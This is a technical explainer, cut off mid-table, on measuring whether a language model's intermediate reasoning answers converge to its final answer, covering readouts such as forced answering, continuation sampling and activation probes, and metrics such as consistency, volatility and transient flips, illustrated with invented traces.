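# Measuring whether a language model's intermediate reasoning converges to its final answer

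## What it means for a chain of reasoning to converge

Many large language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. A trace is the full written reasoning for one question, including the final answer, and it divides into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs. Researchers can cut a trace off after any step and have the model answer from the text so far. A trace converges when these early answers start to match the final answer and keep matching it until the end.

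This word problem from GSM8K, a common set of school math questions, illustrates the measurement. Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90. Each year it grows 7 lemons, which he sells for $1.50 each, and it costs $3 a year to water and feed. After how many years does he start earning money on the tree? The table shows an invented ten-step trace, with the answer a model might give if stopped after each step.

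| Step | Text of the step | Answer if stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tree costs $90 to plant. | 10 |
| 2 | Each year brings 7 lemons at $1.50 each. | 9 |
| 3 | That makes $10.50 a year in sales. | 9 |
| 4 | Water and feed take $3 of it. | 12 |
| 5 | So the yearly profit is $7.50. | 12 |
| 6 | The profit has to cover $90. | 12 |
| 7 | 90 / 7.50 = 12. | 12 |
| 8 | Wait, does the earning start in year 12 or year 13? | 13 |
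| 9 | 12 × 7.50 = 90, so the sums are right. | 12 |
| 10 | The answer is 12 years. | 12 |

The last column is the trace's answer trajectory. Six of its ten entries equal the final answer, so the trace has a consistency of 0.6. The convergence point is the earliest step from which the answer stays equal to the final one. Here that is step 9 rather than step 4, because the answer temporarily changes at step 8. Researchers can choose whether to count such a temporary change. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat a change that reverts within three steps as a transient flip, and smooth such flips away before looking for lasting switches.

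Convergence compares a reasoning trace only with its own final answer, so a trace can converge on a wrong answer. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) includes a trace in which an open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek works out how many years Carlos needs to make a profit after spending $90. The model reaches 12, writes that it should double-check its calculations, and ends on 12 again. After twelve years Carlos has only recovered the $90, so the first year that leaves a profit is the thirteenth, and a strict reader would mark 12 wrong.

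A chain of reasoning converges to the extent that its intermediate states, each consisting of the original question plus the first few steps, already point to the final answer. Several studies use a similar name for a slightly different measurement. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can give the correct answer at some point from whether that answer stays the same at every later point. Both measures need an answer key. If the key is 13, the lemon-tree trace first yields the correct answer at step 8 but doesn't keep it through the later steps, even though the trace converges to 12.

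"The answer at this point" is also somewhat ambiguous. A readout is any procedure that assigns an answer, or a distribution over answers, to a partial trace (a prefix). Forced answering, which the table imitates, cuts the reasoning off and makes the model answer immediately. Continuation sampling has the model continue reasoning from the same prefix many times and counts the final answers. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) gives a simple case where the two disagree. Two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correct, but an answer taken now would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping now would improve accuracy on the first trace and reduce it on the second, even though the forecast of the final result is the same for both.

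### Probabilities, sampling and test sets

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, adds a token to the text, and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's raw score and T is a setting called temperature. A low T concentrates the draw on the most probable tokens, and a high T spreads it more evenly across the vocabulary. Sampling the same question twice usually gives two different traces. Studies of convergence often use both methods. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, sampled traces from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B at temperature 1.0 but decoded the forced answers greedily, so that decoding them added no randomness.

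A model's written reasoning steps are usually called its chain of thought. Researchers first got ordinary models to write these steps by prompting them. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain before they answer, often inside a marked thinking block. The difference in length matters for any measurement taken step by step. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), chains from a 175-billion-parameter assistant averaged four sentences. Qwen3.5-9B generated about 16,000 tokens per chain on a suite of 498 problems.

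An answer of several tokens has a probability too, namely the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Since products shrink with length, researchers prefer the average log-probability per token, or the perplexity, which for an answer of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. The answer's probability is then 0.4, its average log-probability about −0.46 and its perplexity about 1.58. A perplexity of 1 means certainty, and larger values mean a less probable answer.

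Entropy, H = −Σ p log p summed over the possible answers, measures how widely probability is spread among them. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and about 0.69 when two answers share it equally. It doesn't show which answer is ahead. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a trace in which 12 leads at first and 18 later overtakes it. For example, if 12 had 80% of the probability and 18 had 20%, the entropy would be 0.50, and it would be the same if the two percentages were swapped. A plot of entropy could therefore look the same before and after the model changed its answer, which is why the paper tracks the whole distribution.

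AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates correct traces from wrong ones. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

The benchmarks that recur most are these:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems with numerical answers, like the lemon tree.
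- MATH-500: 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, of which most studies use the 198 in the "Diamond" subset.
- AQuA: algebra word problems with five answer options.

The easier benchmarks are no longer difficult for current models. Qwen3.5-9B solved 98.1% of the MATH test problems in Lorup's confirmation set, but only 68.1% of a recent competition set that includes AIME. A trace on an easy problem may converge early simply because the problem needs few steps, so a convergence figure is hard to interpret unless the benchmark is reported with it.

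### Other things called consistency

Self-consistency is the existing concept closest to convergence. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way of choosing an answer. They sampled many traces for each question and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual intuition, that many different lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different wrong answers.

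That intuition depends on the samples being independent, and successive readings from one trace are not, because each covers the same text as the one before plus a little more. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, use the separate term "self-consensus" for agreement within a trace, and they point out that it involves no vote that could outweigh a mistake. In one of their examples, a model gave 37 at ten consecutive readings of a MATH-500 problem, then reached the correct answer, 46, when allowed to continue. Either kind of agreement can occur without the other. Ten traces might all end on 12 after changing answers several times, or one trace might give 12 from its first sentence to its last while the other nine end on 13.

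A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and its prediction of the next token can also settle across those layers. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply the model's output matrix to the state after every layer to get a next-token distribution. A token has settled at the first layer whose distribution is close enough to the final layer's. They measure the share of tokens that settle only in roughly the last 15% of layers. Settling in this sense concerns a single token across layers, whereas convergence in the lemon-tree table concerns the answer to a whole question as the text proceeds.

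Intuitions about convergence across reasoning steps may not apply to convergence across a model's layers. Across eight model variants and four benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be higher when a larger share of tokens settled only in late layers, with an average correlation of about 0.69. However, they computed each correlation over only five bins of traces, and for one model on AIME 2024 it was −0.66.

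Step verification differs from measuring convergence because it checks whether each step follows from what comes before it. The invented lemon-tree trace has no arithmetic errors but scores only 0.6 for consistency, and a trace with an addition error in the middle could score 1 if the model would have given the same answer throughout. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses "temporal faithfulness" to describe whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. Logical faithfulness concerns whether the written premises entail the answer, and causal faithfulness concerns whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation.

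Some papers use the word "consistency" for questions closer to logic. *FACT-E* (2026) defines it as a score from a model that judges, over repeated trials, whether a chain suffices to reach the correct answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) calls a transcript consistent if its answer follows from the direction the reasoning took, and labels it a "reversal" if the reasoning concludes one thing and the final answer is another. Neither measure requires reading answers from an unfinished trace.

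### A short history

The measurement began in 2023 as a test of faithfulness, the degree to which written steps reflect or cause the computation that produced the answer. In a test they called early answering, Lanham and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence, made the model answer, and compared the result with the answer from the complete trace. *Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, March 2025) turned this comparison into a metric called consistency, as part of a tool for mapping many traces at once. Its version needs multiple-choice questions because it locates each state by its distance from the listed options. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, June 2025) removed that restriction by using answers from other sampled traces as the candidates. Its method, CoVo, added volatility, the position of the last state that disagrees with the final answer,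 as a share of the trace's length, and used both scores to train models. Liu and Wang published work the same month that aimed to stop generation once the answer had settled.

Studies in 2026 widened the range of readouts and tasks, and several examined the measure itself. In February, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, estimated the chance of a correct ending by sampling 128 continuations from a prefix. In April, Datta and colleagues extended forced answering beyond mathematics and multiple choice to models that select a software tool or write a search query. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tracked whole answer distributions in sixteen models. They say a model has committed only if there is agreement and one answer also stays above a chosen probability to the end. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 stopping rules based on repeated agreement and found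 none that met their accuracy and savings criteria. By November, Lorup was taking tens of thousands of readings to find which part of a trace a training method removes.

### Why researchers want the measure

One attraction of measuring convergence is that it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a person who spends 30 seconds on each trace needs 50 minutes for a hundred, and reliable training labels are also expensive. If correct traces tend to settle differently from wrong ones, a score computed from the model's own probabilities could flag doubtful answers or substitute for a missing answer key. The lemon tree example suggests that this difference can't be taken for granted, and the score's usefulness depends mostly on it.

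The more immediate reason to measure convergence is to save compute. For half of the Qwen3.5-9B traces on Lorup's hard and confirmation sets, the forced answer had become fixed within the first 36% of the thinking. The tokens after the convergence point made up 54% of all thinking tokens on the hard set and 64% on the confirmation set. Stopping every trace at its convergence point would therefore preserve every answer while using less than half the tokens. But a convergence point depends on what comes after it, so it can't be identified while the trace is still running. Someone watching the lemon-tree trace at step 7 sees four 12s in a row and cannot know that a 13 is coming, or that it will go away again.

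Finally, the measure bears on whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues wanted to detect post-hoc reasoning, which is text the model produces after its conclusion is already guaranteed. This matters to anyone who reads traces to supervise a model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) warns that if a model encodes its answer internally well before the text reflects it, the text may be a poor place to look for early signs of that decision.

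However, a settled answer does not reliably show that the remaining text is idle, and whether the inference holds depends on the readout. Bachmann and colleagues note that a step can be necessary even if it leaves the chance of success unchanged, as with a long multiplication that the model reliably gets right but has to carry out. Continuation sampling would show a settled answer before the multiplication began, whereas forced answering at the same prefix would probably show a wrong one.

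## How to read an answer from an unfinished chain

### Dividing the trace into steps

To read intermediate answers, a researcher first has to decide where to cut the trace. Sentences are the most common unit. Zhou and colleagues find them with a sentence tokenizer, a program that detects sentence boundaries. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut at sentence-final punctuation. They also read an answer from the question alone, so a trace of n sentences gives n + 1 prefixes. Zhang and colleagues use rules such as line breaks, which tend to produce longer steps. Bachmann and colleagues space their cuts evenly along the trace, so each reading covers the same amount of new text, but a cut can fall in the middle of a calculation.

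This choice can change the score considerably. Reading the answer after each of the ten sentences in the lemon-tree trace gave a consistency of 0.6. Suppose instead that the sentences formed three paragraphs, ending at steps 3, 7 and 10, and we read the answer only at the end of each paragraph. The answers would be 9, 12 and 12, so the consistency would be 2/3 and the temporary change to 13 would be missed. If the second paragraph ended one sentence later, at step 8, the answers would be 9, 13 and 12, and the consistency would fall to 1/3.

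Cutting the chain at shorter intervals locates a change in the answer more precisely, but each cut requires another reading of the answer. Scalena and colleagues consider even sentences too coarse a unit, since the answer can settle partway through one, but reading after every clause or token would have taken too much compute. Sentence-level readings also give a three-word sentence the same weight as a long derivation.

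Scalena and colleagues tested whether words such as "wait" mark the places where a model reconsiders. They located the "commitment boundary" of each trace, the sentence at which confidence in the forced answer rises most, and counted the sentences on either side that had a word like "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. The frequencies before and after the boundary were similar in all three models they tested, so cutting only at such words would reduce the number of readings without aiming them at the places where the answer changes.

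### Scoring a list of candidates

For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can compare the probabilities of the listed options at every prefix. Zhou and colleagues define the distance between a prefix s and a candidate c, which has |c| tokens, as

d(s, c) = p(c | s)^(−1/|c|).

The distance between a prefix and a candidate answer is the perplexity of the candidate as a continuation of the prefix. The researcher appends each candidate to the prefix in turn, and the model computes the probabilities of the candidate's tokens without generating anything. Dividing the distances by their sum makes them add up to 1. The candidate with the smallest distance is the answer at that prefix.

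CoVo, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the mean negative log-probability instead:

d(s, c) = −(1/|c|) × log p(c | s).

This is the logarithm of the first distance. The two-token answer from the earlier perplexity example has a distance of 1.58 by the first formula and 0.46 by the second. Both formulas always give the same nearest candidate from a given list, because taking a logarithm preserves order, but their values are not interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues plot the distance to a trace's own answer divided by the distance to its nearest rival, so a value below 1 means that the trace's own answer is closest. If the two-token answer is the trace's own and the nearest rival has a perplexity of 2.5, this ratio is 0.50 with their distance but would be 0.63 with perplexity.

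The exponent −1/|c| can overcorrect for the length of an answer. A one-token answer with probability 0.3 has a perplexity of 3.3. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 has a total probability of 0.16 but a perplexity of 1.8. The readout would choose the second answer even though the model is more likely to write the first. Options that are all single letters avoid this problem.

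Scoring five options at ten prefixes takes 50 short computations. The researcher also needs access to the model's probabilities for text the researcher supplies. Zhou and colleagues excluded GPT-4 and Gemini because their providers did not offer this access publicly. The method also can't detect an answer missing from the candidate list, whether the candidates come from the question or, as in CoVo, from other traces.

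### Why the entropy of the distances is misleading

Zhou and colleagues also compute the entropy of the normalised distances, which they call uncertainty. In an appendix, they interpret a low value as a strong preference for one option. Two cases with three single-token options show that a lower value can instead accompany a weaker preference.

| Probabilities of the options | Entropy of the probabilities | Entropy of the normalised distances |
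|---|---|---|
| 0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

For a single token, the distance is 1/p. In the first case, the two likely options are each at a distance of about 2, while the unlikely one is at 1,000. The unlikely option makes up 99.6% of the total distance, so the entropy of the normalised distances is close to zero. The "uncertainty" is therefore very low because the third option is so improbable, even though the model is evenly split between the other two.

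In the second case, the model is almost certain. Its preferred option has a distance of about 1 and the other two have distances of 1,000, so each rejected option makes up nearly half of the total. The entropy is therefore close to that of an even split between two options.

This problem affects how to read the published curves. Zhou and colleagues found that uncertainty mostly rises during a trace, which they attribute to the model exploring alternatives. But uncertainty could also rise because the model has settled on one option and gives the rest similarly low probabilities. Taking the reciprocal of each distance before normalising fixes the single-token case because it recovers the relative probabilities. The consistency score doesn't need this correction because it depends only on which distance is smallest.

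### Forcing an answer

In forced answering, which doesn't need a list, the researcher takes the question and the first i steps, then adds the marker that closes the model's thinking block and the beginning of an answer. Scalena and colleagues use "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by an opened answer box. The model fills the box by greedy decoding, with a limit of 64 tokens.

Datta and colleagues adapt the opening to the task. For multiple choice, they begin a field named "answer", so the next token is an option letter. For tool selection, they begin a tool call, so the next token identifies the tool. In both tasks, one token is enough to identify the answer, and the researcher can also record its probability. For a search, the model writes the whole query.

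Reading only one token is riskier for numbers. Datta and colleagues restrict their numerical questions to those whose correct answer is a single token. Scalena and colleagues show Qwen3-14B writing 49 as a 4 followed by a 9. If the Qwen3 models that Datta and colleagues use split numbers the same way, the restriction excludes even the 12 in the lemon-tree problem. Reading one token would also record a forced answer of 42 as 4, which would appear to match a final answer of 4.

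The same overlap distorts confidence when a researcher measures it at the first token. In the example above, a model about to answer 420 assigns a high probability to the token 4, which looks like confidence in 49. Scalena and colleagues found such collisions in 11–12% of MATH-500 traces for each of their three models, but in at most about 1% of GPQA-Diamond traces, where the answers are option letters. On AIME 2025, the rate for Google's Gemma 4 was 57%. That model often wrote its final answer as a sum, such as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, which starts with the same token as an intermediate guess of 21. Scalena and colleagues discarded the affected traces. Comparing the complete decoded answers avoids this problem.

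Forced answering takes fairly little compute for research use. Ten readings with a 64-token limit generate at most 640 tokens, although the model also has to process each prefix. Scalena and colleagues still consider up to n + 1 extra passes per trace too much compute for everyday use. The researcher must be able to write into the thinking block and let the model continue from there, but doesn't need any probabilities just to read the answer.

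A greedy answer also doesn't show how probable the other answers are. If the probability of 12 rises from 51% to 95%, the forced answer is 12 throughout. The phrase added to force an answer pushes the model to answer when it might have continued reasoning, and the wording of the phrase can affect which answer appears.

### Letting the model continue

Continuation sampling gives a share rather than a single answer. If the original trace ended on answer y and the model completes it N times from prefix s, the stability at that prefix is

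stability(s, y) = (number of continuations that end on y) / N.

Bachmann and colleagues introduced stability as a variant of "potential", their term for the chance of a correct ending. Unlike potential, stability doesn't require an answer key. The two are equal when the trace ends correctly. To get a single answer at each prefix, a researcher can take the most common ending.

Bachmann and colleagues drew their 128 continuations per prefix at temperature 0.6. They subtracted the prefix's length from the 32,000-token limit so that a later prefix would not benefit from a larger total budget. A share p estimated from N independent samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.5, this is about 4 percentage points with 128 samples and 12.5 points with 16, so small differences between neighbouring prefixes can be noise.

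The cost is high because every sample is a full continuation. For a trace of T tokens with K cut points, Bachmann and colleagues estimate the total as

N × K × T / 2.

The factor of one half is there because continuations from later prefixes are shorter. Measuring ten points on a 16,000-token trace with 128 samples would take about ten million tokens. The model must be able to resume from a partial trace, but the method doesn't require access to its probabilities.

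Forced answering measures what the model would answer now, while continuation sampling measures what it would answer if it kept reasoning. The two can differ, as in the earlier case of a long multiplication. Suppose a school buys 347 desks at $286 each, and the question is how much it pays. The unfinished trace reads, "The total is the number of desks times the price, so I need 347 × 286." The plan is correct, but the model hasn't done the arithmetic yet. Forced to answer here, it might give 99,142. Allowed to continue, it might reach the correct 99,242 in 126 of 128 runs. The forced answer at this prefix would then differ from the final one even though the stability is 0.98.

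The two readouts can also differ in the opposite direction. After step 7 of the lemon-tree trace, the forced answer is 12, which equals the final answer. But perhaps only 80 of 128 continuations would end on 12 and the other 48 would revise it to 13, giving a stability of 0.63. A user who stops the model at step 7 receives 12 either way, so forced answering is the relevant measure for deciding whether to stop there. Continuation sampling is better for finding out whether the answer could still change.

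### Training a probe on activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token, as input. Datta and colleagues use

m = σ(w · h + b),

where h contains the activations of one layer at the last token of a step. The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The output estimates how likely the current answer is to match the final one. For the training examples, they took steps from finished traces and labelled each according to whether it came after the last change in the forced answer. Many traces never changed their answer, so they oversampled the steps that came before a change.

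Scalena and colleagues distinguish three stages. In a "no-guess" state, the confidence in the forced answer is at or below a threshold. A "mid-guess" is a confident answer that differs from the final one, and a "final-guess" is a confident answer that matches it. The threshold is halfway between the confidence with no reasoning and the confidence after all of it, so values of 0.2 and 0.9 would give a threshold of 0.55. Their probe combines the activations of the current sentence with a weighted average of those from recent sentences. It worked best on the last layer of gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4, and on a layer 90% of the way through Qwen3-14B.

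Neither probe identifies the answer itself. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* do, according to Scalena and colleagues, but only from a fixed set of multiple-choice options. A researcher using either of the other two kinds of probe would still need a second readout to reconstruct an answer trajectory.

A trained probe adds very little computation, since the model produces the activations anyway. This makes it practical for deciding when to stop a trace while the model is writing it. Most of the computation goes into running forced answering on all the training traces beforehand. The probe can also learn the biases of that procedure, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge. Probes require access to the model's internals, so researchers can't use them on models available only through a provider's interface.

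### Collecting the answers the text states

Many traces state candidate answers as they go. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, wrote a prompt that instructs a language model to read a complete trace and list these answers in order. A statement counts only if it concerns the quantity the question asks for and the trace presents it as the answer. The prompt excludes intermediate results, even if they appear in an answer box. The model lists an answer each time it occurs, so that confirmations remain visible.

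In the lemon-tree trace, this method would certainly pick up "The answer is 12 years" at step 10, and arguably the result of the division at step 7. It would skip step 8, where year 13 appears only as a possibility, and so miss the temporary change that forced answering detected. The first six steps would give no reading. A consistency score over every step would therefore need a rule for the gaps, such as carrying the last stated answer forward.

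Extraction requires only the text of the trace, which another model reads once. It works well for studying visible revisions, since each entry is an answer stated in the trace. It is less informative about when the answer became available, because a model may be able to give an answer long before writing it down.

### Deciding when two answers match

All readouts that produce free text need a rule for when two answers are the same. Comparing characters alone would count a change from 3/2 to 1.5 as a new answer. Scalena and colleagues first remove differences in spacing and formatting. They then pass mathematical answers to a program that parses the expressions and checks whether they are equal. For multiple choice, they extract the option letter, so "A", "(A)" and "A." all match. If a reading contains no recognisable answer, they label it a no-guess and count it as a mismatch.

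Search queries have no comparable test of equality. Datta and colleagues convert each query to a vector with a sentence encoder, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. They treat two queries as the same if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.9. They don't run the searches, so this test is only a proxy for whether the queries would retrieve the same documents. Two queries that differ only in a year could pass it and still retrieve different pages.

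A similarity threshold also allows gradual drift. If three successive queries have vectors that are each rotated 20 degrees further in the same direction, neighbouring queries have a similarity of 0.94 and count as equal, but the first and third have a similarity of only 0.77. Datta and colleagues count answer switches between neighbouring steps, so their method would count none here, even though the first query doesn't match the last. Comparing every query with the final one would reveal the difference.

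Random sampling could also cause apparent changes, because the model samples its queries at temperature 0.6. The effect seems small at the end of a trace. When Datta and colleagues removed none of the reasoning, Qwen3-4B's forced queries had an average similarity of 0.998 to the originals.

Answer trajectories are even harder to interpret for essays and long agent tasks. Scalena and colleagues tested only problems with verifiable answers, and they note that a single final answer is less well defined when a model uses tools over a long period. An answer trajectory has no clear meaning unless a researcher can say what makes two results equivalent.

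### When a provider hides probabilities or reasoning

If a provider hides probabilities but lets customers resume a partial trace, forced answering and continuation sampling still work. A researcher can estimate the model's confidence by forcing an answer several times at a nonzero temperature. This is a crude substitute for the hidden probabilities, because with 20 samples the standard error is about 11 percentage points when the estimate is near 50%.

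Some interfaces may show the reasoning but not let users continue it. A user can paste the partial trace into a new prompt, but the model then receives it as part of a question and may give a different answer than it would have given inside its own thinking block.

Another option is to give the trace to an open-weight model. Bachmann and colleagues showed that models can use each other's unfinished reasoning. For example, the small model Qwen3-0.6B solved more AIME 2025 problems when given the start of a trace from GPT-OSS-20B. However, the resulting trajectory describes the second model's answers, so a late convergence point might only mean that the weaker model needed more help.

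If the provider withholds the reasoning entirely, evaluators have no prefix to read an answer from. If it provides a summary, they can extract the answers the summary mentions, but its sentences may not correspond to steps in the original trace.

### Choosing a readout

The best method depends on the question, the level of access to the model and the number of traces. The compute requirements below are per trace unless the table states otherwise.

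| Readout | Result at each prefix | Access needed | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | A ranking of the listed answers | Probabilities of supplied text | One short computation per candidate and prefix | Multiple-choice questions |
| Forced answering | The answer the model would give now | Ability to write into the thinking block | One short answer per prefix | Finding what a user would get by stopping early |
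| Continuation sampling | The share of continuations reaching each answer | Ability to resume a partial trace | N full continuations per prefix | Finding whether the outcome is still open, on a small set of traces |
| Activation probe | Usually whether the answer is final | The model's internal activations | Labelling a training set once, then very little per trace | Monitoring many traces during generation |
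| Extraction from text | The answers stated so far, if any | The full written trace | One reading by another model | Studying visible revisions, including in closed models that show their reasoning |

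## How to score the stability of one trace

Suppose a researcher forces an answer from the question alone, then again after each step of a ten-step trace. That gives eleven readings, A0 to A10. A0 uses no reasoning and A10 uses all of it. The scores below all use this invented trajectory, which ends on 18:

| Reading | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | A7 | A8 | A9 | A10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
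| Answer | 12 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

### Consistency and volatility

Zhang and colleagues, who developed CoVo, define the consistency of a trace with T steps as

consistency = (number of states from A0 to A(T−1) that match the final answer) / T.

Here T is 10, and five of the ten states from A0 to A9 (A2, A5, A6, A8 and A9) match 18, so the consistency is 0.5. The formula leaves out A10, which would nearly always match.

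Other ways of counting give slightly different values. The lemon-tree score of 0.6 covered steps 1 to 10. Counting from the question alone to step 9 would lower it to 0.5, assuming the model doesn't answer 12 before any reasoning. Zhou and colleagues compare every state, including the last, with the answer read at the last state, so one reading always matches. Averaging their score over all eleven readings of the same trace gives 6/11, or 0.55. The automatic match affects short traces more, since it is one of only three readings on a two-step trace.

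Volatility measures how late the last disagreement comes:

volatility = (index of the last state that does not match the final answer) / T.

The last mismatch is A7, so the volatility is 0.7. A second trace that gives 12 at its first five readings and 18 from then on also has a consistency of 0.5, but its last mismatch is A4, so its volatility is only 0.4. The model changed its answer once in the second trace and five times in the first, and consistency alone would not distinguish them.

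The two scores do constrain each other. Every state after the last mismatch has to match, so for any trace with at least one mismatch

consistency ≥ 1 − volatility − 1/T.

Subtracting this lower bound from the consistency gives the share of states at which the model's answer matched its final answer but later changed. For the main trajectory, the consistency is 0.5 and the bound is 0.2, so the share is 0.3, made up of A2, A5 and A6. For the trace with a single change, the share is zero.

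### Locating the convergence point

Liu and Wang divide the convergence point by the number of steps and call the result the Answer Convergence Ratio. In the main trajectory, the answer settles at step 8 of 10, so the ratio is 0.8.

Datta and colleagues instead record the index of the last switch,

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁,

and set t* to −1 if the answer never changes. Here t* is 7, because A7 is 24 and A8 is 18. The convergence point is always t* + 1, and the volatility is t*/T whenever there is a mismatch. Volatility, the convergence ratio and the last switch therefore all locate the same event, and reporting all of them adds nothing.

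Volatility and the convergence point differ for very stable traces. If the only mismatch is A0, the model needed the first step to find its answer, and the volatility is 0/10 = 0. If there is no mismatch, the model needed no reasoning. CoVo's formula then has no last mismatch to use, and the natural convention is again a volatility of 0. The convergence point distinguishes the two traces, since it is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

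A ratio in steps can also misrepresent how much text came before the answer settled. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* locates each reading by the share of reasoning tokens before it. If the first eight steps of the main trajectory took 300 of its 500 tokens, the convergence ratio would be 0.8 in steps but 0.6 in tokens. Datta and colleagues also report the text generated after the final switch, which would be 200 tokens here.

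When a trace has no switch, the definition of Datta and colleagues counts the whole trace as coming after the final switch. However, their averages appear to exclude such traces. For Qwen3-4B on tool selection, 97.7% of traces never switched, but the reported average share of tokens after the final switch was only 41%. The average would have been close to 100% if it had included those traces.

The convergence point is defined only once the trace has ended. If the model had stopped after step 4, its final answer would have been 12, its convergence point step 3 and its volatility 0.5. If it had stopped after step 7, its final answer would have been 24 and its convergence point step 7. Liu and Wang therefore wait for complete traces before labelling the steps they use to train their stopping classifier. A trace that reaches its token limit without answering has no convergence point. *APR* (2026)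 describes such failures, in which a model kept generating redundant text until it ran out of tokens. Researchers should count these traces separately, because treating the last reading as the final answer would make some of them look settled.

### Switches, transient flips and smoothing

The number of switches is the number of times a reading differs from the one before it. The main trajectory has five switches: to 18 at A2, back to 12 at A3, to 18 at A5, to 24 at A7 and back to 18 at A8.

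Some of these changes are brief. Datta and colleagues count a transient flip when the model leaves an answer for at most k readings and then returns to it. With their default of k = 3, the trajectory has three flips:

- 12 disappears at A2 and returns at A3.
- 18 disappears at A3 and returns at A5.
- 18 disappears at A7 and returns at A8.

The 12s at A3 and A4 return to the earlier answer but also interrupt the 18s, so the flip count doesn't identify which answer was dominant. The published formula also counts only flips that start from readings A0 to A(n−k−1), here A0 to A6. It would miss the temporary 13 in the lemon-tree trace, because that flip starts from the 12 at step 7.

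Datta and colleagues remove brief changes with hold-for-k smoothing, which accepts a new answer only after k consecutive readings agree and keeps the last accepted answer until then. With k = 2, the main trajectory becomes 12 through step 5 and 18 from step 6. One switch remains, and the settling point moves from step 8 to step 6.

A larger k doesn't necessarily make the settling point earlier. With k = 3, the smoothed trajectory switches to 18 only after three 18s in a row, which first happens at A10. If it starts on 12, it therefore settles only at step 10. The same readings can settle at step 6, 8 or 10 depending on the smoothing, so a smoothed value should always appear with its k and the raw value. Datta and colleagues report both raw and smoothed results. For Qwen3-4B, smoothing raised the average number of tokens after the last switch from 555 to 867 on multiple-choice questions, but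 lowered it from 148 to 107 on search queries. The delay in switching may explain part of that drop, although smoothing also changes which traces still contain a switch.

Smoothing is useful for studying lasting changes of answer. It is less suitable for predicting what a user would get by stopping early, since a user who stops the main trace at step 7 gets 24 even if that answer lasts only briefly. Hold-for-k uses only past readings, so it can run while the model is writing, but it can't determine whether the latest accepted switch will be the last.

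The commitment boundary of Scalena and colleagues instead marks the largest rise in confidence from one step to the next. They also rescale the confidence as

(pᵢ − p₀) / (pₙ − p₀),

so that 0 is the level without reasoning and 1 the level after the full trace. The rescaled value becomes unstable when the two levels are close. They exclude traces in which confidence in the correct answer rises by less than 0.5, along with those that the model already answers correctly without reasoning.

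The largest rise in confidence may not occur at the convergence point. Suppose confidence jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 at step 5 of the main trajectory, drops to 0.6 at step 7 and rises to 0.9 at step 8. The boundary would be step 5, even though the answer later changes to 24 and back. This definition works best when one rise is much larger than the others. Scalena and colleagues found this pattern in gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, where the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

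### Scoring the whole distribution

A trajectory of single answers shows the most likely answer at each step but not how much more likely it is than the others. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of every answer by sampling continuations. The table gives invented probabilities in which the most likely answer at each step matches the main trajectory.

| Step | P(12) | P(18) | P(24) | Effective number of answers |
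|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.23 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.57 |
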